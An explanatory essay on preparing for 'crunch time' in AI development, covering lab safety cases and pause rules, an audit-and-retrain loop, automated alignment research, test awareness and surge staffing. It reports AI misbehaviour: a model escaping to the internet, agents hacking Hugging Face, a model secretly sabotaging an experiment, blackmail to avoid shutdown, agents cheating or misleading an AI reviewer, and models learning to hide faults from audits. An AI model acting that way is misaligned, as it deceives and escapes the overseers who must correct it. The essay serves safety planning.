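METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that companies' safety frameworks specify when to test models and set conditions for halting development or release if safeguards fall short. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model reaches the "High" threshold, the company won't release it until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

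In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability that did not involve a release. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It also set a rule that a flagged process stops if nobody clears the alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI kept many other workloads paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

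OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before anyone continues a reinforcement learning run on a leading model. The company would like these to be full safety cases but calls that an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Buhl and colleagues had already recommended safety cases to AI companies in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which also discussed what still had to happen before the method could substantially inform decisions.

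Bu (2026), in the Chinese-language article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety rules for AI training"), explains how approval works:

1. The team running the training writes the safety case, which covers how it trains the model to behave, how it isolates the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent, looking for holes and giving a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it.
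3. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, training stops automatically if a priority alert goes unanswered for too long.
5. If someone finds a new flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. After a serious incident, the company has to investigate the cause, publish its findings and tell affected outsiders as soon as it can.

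The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), praised the guidelines as far ahead of existing practice but doubted that following all of them would make a very advanced AI safe. He wanted more people to hold vetoes, including board members and technical staff, so that the power wouldn't sit at one level of management. He also wanted an attempt to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. That is a sensible change for a company trying to learn early, because a blocked attempt shows as much about the model's intentions as a successful one and does much less damage.

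The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) noted that OpenAI's September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning and left out the use of models by staff and customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, fills some of that gap. It describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. During research, when staff know least about whether a model is aligned, they rely mainly on isolation and monitoring, and they now train the leading models with no live internet access. OpenAI said that these requirements slow its releases.

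The rules had already been tested once. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) ("OpenAI reveals a loss-of-control scare") by the Chinese outlet IT Home (IT之家). The article also reports that OpenAI had built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

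The outside judges that Bowman found missing have also begun to appear. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers, whether hard tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each question covers a way in which answers to the others could mislead. For instance, a model that behaves well in tests might still misbehave in internal use, and finding no misbehaviour there means little if nobody could have detected it.

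In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

### What the plans share and what they lack

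The table compares Bowman's list, Hobbhahn's plan and the rules OpenAI published between August and November 2026. A dash means none of them gives an answer.

| Task | Who asks for it | Owner | Deadline | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor what models do | All three | Hobbhahn wants a full team; OpenAI has staff on call | 30 minutes to clear an alert at OpenAI | A flagged action |
| Build safeguards against a hostile model and attack them to check | All three | Bowman's stress-testing team | Continuous at OpenAI | – |
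| Test for dangerous abilities or behaviour | All three | – | Bowman wants tests ready one danger level early | In Bowman's second chapter, every significant advance |
| Secure models and research systems | All three | Company security teams | Hobbhahn would give them new models about three months before release | The model reaches a set danger level |
| Write a safety case | Bowman, OpenAI | At OpenAI, the senior leader in charge of the run | Before the run starts or continues | Every reinforcement learning run on a leading model |
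| Keep the model's reasoning readable | Hobbhahn, OpenAI | – | – | – |
| Be able to pause | Bowman, OpenAI | At OpenAI, any one senior reviewer | 35 seconds from the stop order | An unanswered alert, or a flaw in the safety case |
| Bring in outside assessors | Bowman, OpenAI | Independent organisations | Four months for Apollo's first assessment | – |
| Strengthen defences outside the company | Bowman | The company, with governments | – | – |
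| Prepare for the possibility that AI systems have interests of their own | Bowman | – | Before the second chapter | – |
| Declare that crunch time has begun | None | – | – | – |
| Get rivals to stop as well | None | – | – | – |
| Describe a working method for aligning AI far more capable than people | None | – | – | – |

The firm deadlines are for reactions that take seconds or minutes. The tasks with the longest lead times, such as security against foreign intelligence services or stronger defences outside the company, have no calendar dates. Bowman tied his deadlines to model ability, which makes sense if nobody knows when each level will arrive, but a company can then reach a level two years before it is ready. Without a rule for declaring crunch time, it is also unclear who would move the company from one chapter to the next, although the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*,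 has published advice on who should make such decisions.

### Objections and replies

A researcher who replied to Bowman thought he had scheduled the strictest security too late. Bowman put protection against the most capable state attackers in his second chapter, when models can already do nearly all remote work. The critic wanted it as soon as AI makes the company's researchers more than five times as productive, because such a model would already be well worth stealing. In the invented history above, research reaches nearly that pace 24 months after AI first speeds it up, so a two-year security programme would have to start at the first sign of a speedup.

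Bowman chose this order to limit disruption to research. He described the lower standard as roughly the most the company could do without heavily disrupting its research, and the higher one might cut researchers' computers off from outside networks. The critic agreed that the higher standard would be very disruptive, especially if adopted in a hurry. Many OpenAI projects stood idle in August 2026 while engineers moved them, which suggests that adding security late is also disruptive. Those changes were mainly meant to stop models from escaping rather than prevent theft, so they are only a rough guide to how much defending against spies would disrupt research.

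Other readers thought Hobbhahn's plan neglected government. One described it as a plan for a world where governments stay out and only technical tools are available. That reader argued that governments sometimes act very suddenly, as the United States did with the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that some safety work should aim to get them involved and make their involvement useful. Hobbhahn said he would love to see someone write a plan for this.

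The events of 2026 partly support the objection. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). It also called for international standards and said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, 2026). Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until outside experts had approved its safeguards. Some Californian and European rules already apply, and OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with them, but the framework mostly covers models that the company has already released. The main protections for training runs are still ones the companies chose for themselves.

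The most basic objection is that nobody knows how to do the central task. Before the end of the second chapter, Bowman wanted either a complete solution to alignment or something nearly as hard, such as AI that reliably accepts correction. He expected AI systems to do much of the research. Mowshowitz replied that a company must do everything else on the list, but that for this part "there is no script". Bowman's defenders pointed to early systems that already do small pieces of alignment research by themselves. Sceptics answered that success with weak systems is little evidence that the same approach would work on AI far more capable than people.

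Bowman's critic on security would avoid the problem by not building such AI for years. Developers would instead stop at systems roughly as good as top human experts, make them trustworthy enough to rely on, and use them to buy time. Another reader doubted that the American government could enforce such a halt worldwide. The halt would require governments to agree to something they have never tried, though Bowman's own plan depends on researchers solving a very hard scientific problem on schedule.

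The same critic thought companies would probably miss any reasonable safety target in the early period, and wanted them to plan for that in writing. A company would either accept that it may have to shut down or publish the lower standard under which it would continue. Developers haven't done much of this, perhaps because neither option is attractive to publish. Anthropic did move towards the second in February 2026, when it weakened its pledge to pause.

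### Do checklists work?

Surgery offers better evidence than AI on whether a checklist changes what people do. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports a study of eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, New Delhi and Manila. Surgical teams began using a 19-item World Health Organization checklist, which they read aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. For example, they confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and counted the sponges and needles. The death rate fell from 1.5% among the 3,733 patients studied before the change to 0.8% among the 3,955 studied after it, and the rate of serious complications fell from 11% to 7%.

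Ontario then pushed its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists and made them publish how often they used the lists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted its list. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with a fall in deaths of up to about 20%, but not with anything like the halving in the eight hospitals.

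The eight hospitals differed from Ontario's in several ways. They had volunteered, and a local team at each one trained the staff and showed them where their practice fell short. Some were in poor countries and had much more room to improve. Neither study had a control group, and staff in the eight hospitals knew that researchers were watching. A later Norwegian trial dealt with part of this problem by introducing the list to surgical units in random order, and complications there fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The list can therefore work in a rich country, at least when hospitals introduce it carefully.

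Ontario's hospitals reported using their surgical checklists in more than nine out of ten operations. These self-reported figures show only that someone recorded the checklist as done, and a team can tick every box without pausing to talk. Even in the eight-hospital study, where researchers checked, the share of patients who received all six of the basic precautions tracked rose only from about a third to a little over half.

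Parts of OpenAI's guidelines resemble the surgical checklist because they cover steps that staff already know how to take but may skip under pressure, such as keeping tamper-proof records, answering an alert and getting a written dissent. Many of Bowman's 19 goals are unsolved research problems, which a checklist can remind people of but can't solve. Surgical checklists are also easier to test, because surgeons perform thousands of operations and can count the deaths. An AI developer may carry out only a few major training runs a year and can't wait for a catastrophe to learn whether its checklist worked.

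Ontario also came close to running the LeCun Test, Bowman's standard that a framework should at least fail visibly when a sceptic carries it out. The province got hospitals to adopt a good surgical checklist whether or not their surgeons believed in it, and the expected benefit didn't appear. The failure was hard to see because reported compliance was nearly perfect. Similarly, a dissent report that a colleague writes in ten minutes would look as good in OpenAI's files as a careful one. Outside assessors would have a better chance of noticing the difference if they could read the records and say so when a company withholds them.

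## Which safety experiments can be ready before a new model exists?

A developer has little time to check a new model carefully, because it wants to sell the model and use it to build the next one, and rivals are close behind. During crunch time, new models would also arrive faster. In the invented history above, software efficiency doubles about every five and a half weeks by the time research runs at nearly five times the old pace. If a team needed three months to write a test at that point, software efficiency would double more than twice before the test was ready.

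Much of the work in an experiment doesn't involve the model, so people can do it months before the model exists.

### What a team can build early

A pipeline that is ready to run needs at least these parts:

- Test suites, with situations in which a faulty model would misbehave and harmless lookalikes that show how often the tests raise false alarms. The assessment that Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 4.6 gives an idea of the range. It covers honesty, attempts to game a score, the ability to sabotage work, and whether the model notices that someone is testing it.
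- Training data for correcting faults that earlier models have shown.
- Models with known faults. Researchers train a fault into a model on purpose, then see whether auditors who don't know about it can find it.
- Analysis code that reduces thousands of conversations to a few numbers, and that staff have already run on an older model.
- Pass and fail criteria.
- Reserved compute, so that the safety team doesn't have to queue behind the people training and selling the model.
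- Access agreements with outside researchers, which settle what they may see and publish. The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, has tested several Claude models for attempts to sabotage safety research. Lawyers can negotiate that kind of access before there is a model to test.

Criteria are easier to write honestly before anyone has seen the results, because people under pressure to release a model tend to read borderline results generously. The number of test questions also affects how strict a criterion is. For example, a rule might reject a fix if it makes the model clearly worse at ordinary tasks, meaning that the 95% confidence ranges for its scores before and after don't overlap. On a 200-question test, a fix could lower the score from 80% to 69% and still pass. On a 2,000-question test, it would fail if the score dropped below about 76%. A team can choose the number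 of questions by trying the rule on an old model.

### Anthropic's bumpers

The clearest plan for using these parts together is Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from 2025. It gives its author's own opinions, though the idea had already shaped much of the company's safety research. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The author doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to get it right at the first throw, and proposes to concentrate on catching and correcting the misses. The process has seven steps:

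1. Start with a model that has learned to predict text but not yet to behave as an assistant.
2. Train it to be helpful, harmless and honest.
3. Audit it several times during that training, using many methods at once, such as examining its internal workings and questioning it outside its usual role as an assistant.
4. If an audit turns up a warning sign, quickly find the approximate cause.
5. Go back to a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from before the problem, change the training and try again.
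6. Repeat until the warning signs stop. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, change plans and explain as well as possible why alignment looks so hard.
7. Release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. A serious warning sign sends the team back to step 4.

The plan depends on two predictions: that the loop will end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model that gets through it is very likely to be aligned.

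The author expects the loop to end because ordinary training methods mostly work. When models do misbehave, the cause has generally been an understandable training mistake, such as a task whose automatic grading the model could cheat or a batch of badly labelled data. For example, partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks in tests. Changes to the training reduced the problem, but the released model still took shortcuts that could frustrate its users.

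The author trusts a model that passes because evading half a dozen different methods at once would be very hard. A model not much cleverer than the people checking its work would have to plan harm without showing it in its written reasoning or internal signals, and tell real opportunities from staged ones. The author expects both predictions to fail once AI reasons far better than people, and hopes that trustworthy AI researchers will be helping to find something better by then.

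Evidence since 2025 is mixed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it also pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. This shows that the tests miss some faults, but it doesn't show that a dangerous one could get through.

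### How the loop could end with a model that hides its faults

Each retraining removes a warning sign. It may also remove the fault that caused the sign, or it may only teach the model not to show the fault. The author calls this selection pressure against the bumpers and accepts it as a real drawback of the plan.

A simple calculation shows how much it could matter. Let s be the chance that one attempt at training produces a sound model, and m the chance that the audits miss a fault when there is one. Suppose that the team keeps trying until a model passes, that every sound model passes, and that each attempt has the same odds. The chance that the model that finally passes is faulty is then

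(1 − s)m / (s + (1 − s)m)

With invented values, this gives:

| Attempts that produce a sound model | Final model faulty if audits miss 5% of faulty models | Final model faulty if audits miss 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 12% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |

A 5% miss rate is tolerable if sound models are common. If they are rare, the team audits many faulty models, any of which could slip through, and at the same miss rate it ends up with a faulty model almost a third of the time. Selection pressure makes this worse by raising the miss rate, m, from one round to the next.

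A team doesn't know s, but it can count its failures. It would need fewer than two attempts on average with the better odds in the first column, and about seven with the worse odds. A long run of failures therefore suggests that sound models are rare, so the team should be more suspicious of the one that passes. This is a reason to agree on a maximum number of retrainings beforehand. The author also suggests adding new kinds of audit late in the process if there have been many rounds.

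The author thinks it plausible that a full set of excellent audits could withstand thousands of rounds, while two or three audits might fail after a handful. These are guesses, and they depend on the audits being largely independent. If six audits each miss 30% of faulty models and their errors are unrelated, together they would miss fewer than one in a thousand. They could together miss close to 30% if all six fail whenever a model detects that it is being tested.

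To find such weaknesses in advance, the essay proposes a red team of researchers who know every audit and try to build a harmful model that passes them all. If they succeed, the developer can fix the weakness before a real model exploits it. If they fail, that is weak evidence of safety, because they can try only a few of the many ways a model might be misaligned.

Some findings should stop the loop. If a model's internal signals show it working out how to evade the audits, retraining it until those signals disappear would defeat the purpose. Most findings will be less clear. The author would react when well-informed experts think that a model is less aligned than expected, or that there is a real chance of severe misalignment. How deeply to investigate would depend partly on whether competitors were taking bigger risks. This standard is weakest when the race is closest, so it is a poor substitute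 for a team's written criteria.

### What automated researchers can already do

Finding a fix in step 5 is slow if people do all the work. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) described an AI agent that reduced several known safety failures with little human help. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested the idea on ten failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner later changed the title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which is closer to what they found.

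For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the published research, proposed training methods and tested them on a small, openly available model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents shared their results and kept going for up to 48 hours. They aimed to improve the model's scores on three to five safety tests without making it clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The researchers withheld one further test from the agents to check whether the improvement was real.

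The agents' top method improved the hidden-test score on all ten failures. The researchers also applied one leading method for each failure to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the methods still worked. Each search scored roughly 150 methods against the same tests, so the gains on the hidden test are some evidence that the methods can hold up under selection pressure. But the small models had no apparent reason to deceive their testers, so the results might differ for a model that was trying to pass.

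The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people submitted ideas for, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The human ideas, 30 in total, came from 28 researchers who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. They cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

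Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of many noisy scores, which biases it upwards. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better, with more time and stronger incentives.

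The same researchers then ran a test closer to crunch time, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. The agent could only write training data, not invent new methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best, using around 2,400 examples, reached 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after its full training. This doesn't show that 60 hours can replace ordinary alignment training, because the agent was working to improve its score on that same audit, which covered only the ten chosen failures.

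A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a lucky score. In eight, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve each method. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts, but the researchers note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions whose answers can't be scored automatically. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. An agent running on Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of AI usage and computing power to answer each one. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers.

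The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although most colleagues the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected technical errors to stop them. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents started with sensible ideas, dropped them after small, badly designed tests, and settled for weak negative results. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Both runs used less than half of the AI budget.

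Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were judging AI-written work. But a repeat of one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

Agents can already search for a fix if someone has turned the problem into a score that is hard to cheat, but they are much worse at deciding what would count as an answer. The studies therefore suggest that people who want to use AI labour during crunch time should spend the time beforehand writing good tests. Software should also enforce the rules that the agents work under. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to explore for longer but let another AI waive the requirement, and the agents still stopped early. Chen and colleagues used a scoring program that only scored methods the monitor had approved.

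### The first 14 days

The durations in the schedule below are invented for illustration, except the three days for retraining, which roughly match the 60 hours in the Opus 4.8 experiment. The schedule assumes that all the parts listed earlier exist when the checkpoint arrives.

| Days | Work | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Run the analysis code on the new model and recalibrate the tests | The checkpoint |
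| 1–3 | Train known faults into copies of the model | The checkpoint |
| 1–4 | Fit the interpretability tools to the new model | The checkpoint |
| 1–6 | Outside researchers run their own tests | The checkpoint |
| 3–5 | Run the behavioural tests and measure how well the model recognises them | Recalibrated tests |
| 4–6 | Auditors look for the planted faults without knowing which copies have them | The altered copies |
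| 5–6 | Examine the model's internal workings | The fitted tools |
| 7 | Compare all results with the agreed criteria | Everything above |
| 8 | Trace the cause of any failure | The comparison |
| 9–11 | Search for a fix and retrain | A likely cause |
| 12–13 | Repeat the tests, adding some that the search never used | The retrained model |
| 14 | Decide whether to release, retrain again or stop | The repeated tests |

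The first seven jobs add up to 23 days of work but take six days when they overlap. Adding staff to the behavioural tests wouldn't shorten that, because those tests finish on day 5. The planted faults, the interpretability work and the outside tests each take six days, so the team would have to speed up all three to reach a decision sooner.

From day 8, most of the steps have to be done in sequence. The team could start searching for a fix on day 5, based on the first behavioural results, but it would then be training against a few tests before knowing whether the others showed the same thing. Each further retraining adds a week, so three rounds would take until day 28. If the cause lies early in training, the fix may mean repeating weeks of expensive work, which preparation could not shorten to three days.

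### Do old experiments work on new models?

The schedule allows two days for recalibration, which is optimistic if tests and fixes from old models don't carry over to the new one. In published cases, both have failed to carry over.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. The agents had to get a strong model to perform as well as possible when trained only on a weaker model's labels. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

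The agents had done this on two small models and one set of conversations. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, but another leading method made the programming results worse. When the researchers applied one of the agents' better ideas to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tried only one idea, with a simple way of reading the model's preferences, and suspected a better attempt might have worked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports more generally that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

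Chen and colleagues had more success with larger models, but even those were far smaller than the leading ones. They found that agents working on a single test didn't produce fixes that generalised, which is a reason to use several tests. Nobody has checked whether a fix survives extensive further training on other tasks. Until somebody does, a team should run its final tests after the last training step.

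Tests can fail because the new model recognises them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested. The evaluator had access and a working set of tests, but could no longer rely on the results.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use by showing them records of both and asking which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Anthropic's rise is partly due to model size, since the comparison starts with a small model, but the trend is still discouraging for anyone hoping to reuse old tests.

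A model that recognises a test may or may not behave differently in it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research found a model behaved covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about its situation. This is strong evidence that test awareness can make a model look safer than it is. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and other work suggesting that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A team therefore has to measure both abilities in each new model.

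The setting matters as well. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if a task looks like a test only because it is so unusual, a model might be equally suspicious when it meets the same task in real use, in which case the test would still predict its behaviour. This doesn't apply to tests with artificial details that real use lacks.

A test can also miss misbehaviour because researchers built it around a different model. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on tests from 2025 in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new kinds of misbehaviour in new scenarios. In one, an AI research assistant objected to an experiment it had to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and ten of the other eleven models never did. But the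 researchers developed the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that low rates in other models may only mean that they hadn't found a version that would elicit sabotage from those models. Twenty runs without sabotage are also compatible with a true rate as high as about 16%.

### Making a pipeline easy to adapt

The parts of an experiment that depend on a particular model should be easy to replace. Li and colleagues built their pipeline so that users can add new models, tests and conversations, and it needs only the access that an ordinary paying customer has. They collect new test records from each model because the style of the model that wrote a conversation affected how much it seemed like a test. They also choose questions separately for each model, using a fifth of the data to find the best combination of up to five from a set of 20. The search is quick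 once the model has answered the questions. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them on every model, which understated some models' ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08.

Fixes are harder to prepare in advance than the tools for finding them. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, the agent searched for new training data on the new model instead of reusing a recipe from the small models. The researchers replaced the old tests with longer simulated conversations because leading models already work as agents. They also rejected any fix that made the model more likely to recognise tests or refuse harmless requests. Anthropic has published the software from the main study for other developers to use on their own models. A developer that keeps such a search running on its current model will have working software and trained staff when the next model arrives,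 even if none of the old fixes work.

Some parts can't be ready in advance, because an agent can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has seen yet. The schedule therefore needs people with free time to write new tests in the first week. A team can easily check the rest beforehand by moving the whole pipeline from one existing model to another and timing each step. If recalibration takes ten days instead of two, the team would learn from this trial that it can't compare its results with the agreed criteria until day 14, when the schedule was supposed to end.

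## Where would extra people, money and computing power come from?

The 14-day schedule works only if some people have free time in the first week and the safety team has computing power that nobody else is using. Few organisations keep spare staff or idle chips. In crunch time, a developer, funder or government would have to find both within weeks, while everyone else was looking too, so a lot would depend on what it had arranged beforehand.

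### People

Surge staffing means adding trained people quickly for a limited emergency. Newcomers take up a team's time before they save any, because the people who have to teach them are already the busiest and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Fred Brooks, who managed the writing of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, later wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule programmers still quote.

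Suppose each newcomer needs t months of training, produces nothing in that time, and takes up a share s of an experienced colleague's time. After training, the newcomer gets p times as much done as that colleague. The team has made up the lost work after

t(1 + s/p)

months. With two months of training, half of a colleague's time and newcomers who end up half as productive (all invented values), that takes four months. In a three-month emergency the team would have done better without the help. If the newcomers already knew the tools and needed only two weeks, the team would break even after one month. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a mild version of the problem. Several people spent part of their time helping her with a grant programme at Open Philanthropy, and she thought she might have got through the grants faster alone.

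Britain tried a mass recall of former health staff at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020, health profession regulators wrote to nearly 70,000 people who had retired in the previous three years, according to NHS England's *Focus on recruitment*. They later wrote to people who had been out of practice for longer. A ministerial answer republished on Parallel Parliament describes the state of the recall in July 2020.

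| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Received the first round of letters | nearly 70,000 |
| Completed the pre-employment checks | 15,245 |
| Deployed to acute (mainly hospital) services "for employment" | 8,755 |
| Employed across the NHS 111 phone line, Test and Trace, acute trusts and social care | 2,140 |

The wording of the third row suggests that the scheme had passed 8,755 people on to hospitals, not that all of them had started work. NHS England's *Clinicians considering a return to the NHS* later reported that over 4,000 people had returned to work through the scheme, roughly a quarter of those who had cleared the checks by July. The total number of returners was higher, because some went straight back to a local hospital without using the national scheme.

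Low demand explains part of the gap. The health service coped with the first peak better than planners had feared, and NHS England told volunteers in *Thank you for your support for the NHS* (2020) that many parts of the service had met their immediate needs by redeploying existing staff. But volunteers also complained of delays. In the health service journal HSJ's *Almost 1,300 former NHS staff have returned to work in South East*, a retired consultant said that re-registering as a doctor had been quick and easy. NHS England sent a form about skills and availability a week later, and the consultant never heard back. Ministers had set no target time for deploying people, and some steps were outside the scheme's control, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. In the South West, about 1,600 returners were still "ready to deploy" and unused in August, according to NHS South, Central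 and West, a support body that worked on the scheme there.

The regulators did their part quickly, but people had to wait for a particular employer to offer them a particular job. Because demand was low, nobody knows whether the scheme would have moved faster if hospitals had been overflowing.

The same pool of returners was useful for a job with clear limits. After suspending assessments of patients' long-term care needs for six months, the health service had 38,484 outstanding and six months to finish them. Midlands and Lancashire CSU's *Bringing back staff to continuing healthcare* describes how the organisers recruited and trained returners for that one task and had them work remotely. An AI developer might have similar jobs for outsiders, such as reading conversations that a monitor has flagged.

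The United States has a standing reserve for health emergencies, the Medical Reserve Corps. The government set it up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when doctors and nurses came to New York to help and officials had no quick way to check who they were. Local units now recruit volunteers, verify their licences and train them in advance. Unlike many of the British returners, these volunteers already belong to an organisation that knows what they can do.

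Employers can avoid most of these steps by moving the staff they already have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large example. In early April, when its security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Researchers rotated out of model training to help with safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, and most teams had done so by early summer.

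That is two or three months from start to finish, far faster than anyone could have hired 150 engineers. The engineers already had contracts, accounts, managers and some knowledge of the company's systems. The exit criteria probably also made their old managers more willing to lend them, since the managers knew that the loan would end.

Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month from April. Its teams had been producing new tasks faster than reviewers could vet them, and some tasks rewarded cheating. The freeze stopped new work from reaching the reviewers and gave the people who had built the tasks time to test and fix them. The company flagged over 10% of the tasks in use. A freeze like this frees up labour without hiring, because the people who know the work best stop adding to it and check it instead.

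The redeployment's extra monitoring didn't properly cover tests of the models' abilities, especially tests run by outside organisations. In July the company reported that Claude models had reached real computer systems from a misconfigured outside test. A surge can miss risks that its leaders don't think to guard against. It also can't supply judgement that few people have. Some human reviewers dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and it isn't obvious that more reviewers with less experience would have done better.

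Governments and small research groups don't have 150 engineers to reassign. The US Army took a small step towards a reserve of outside experts in 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers, though they were to advise on military technology, not AI safety. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposes that if automated AI research passes a risk threshold, policy would reward companies for moving their staff and computing power into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely.

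A reserve of AI specialists for governments or outside evaluators would need an up-to-date list of names and skills, signed confidentiality agreements, and security clearance for anyone who might see a leading model's internals. Members' skills would go out of date faster than a nurse's because the tools change every few months, so members would have to practise on the host's current systems. Getting employers' consent may be the hardest part, because many of the best people work for the developers, who will need them most when the reserve is called up. Each member would also need a named supervisor with a task ready, which the British scheme failed to provide.

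### Money

In an emergency, a funder can send money in days if somebody has the authority to approve it. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its charitable foundation could no longer pay the grants it had promised to hundreds of people. Open Philanthropy put out an emergency call for proposals and needed extra people to handle the replies. Cotra, who had worked there for more than six years without making a grant, made around 50 in about six weeks.

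She could do it because she already knew the field and the organisation, which in effect made her an internal reserve. It also helped that another funder had already chosen most of these people. The drawback was that she couldn't look closely at any one grant.

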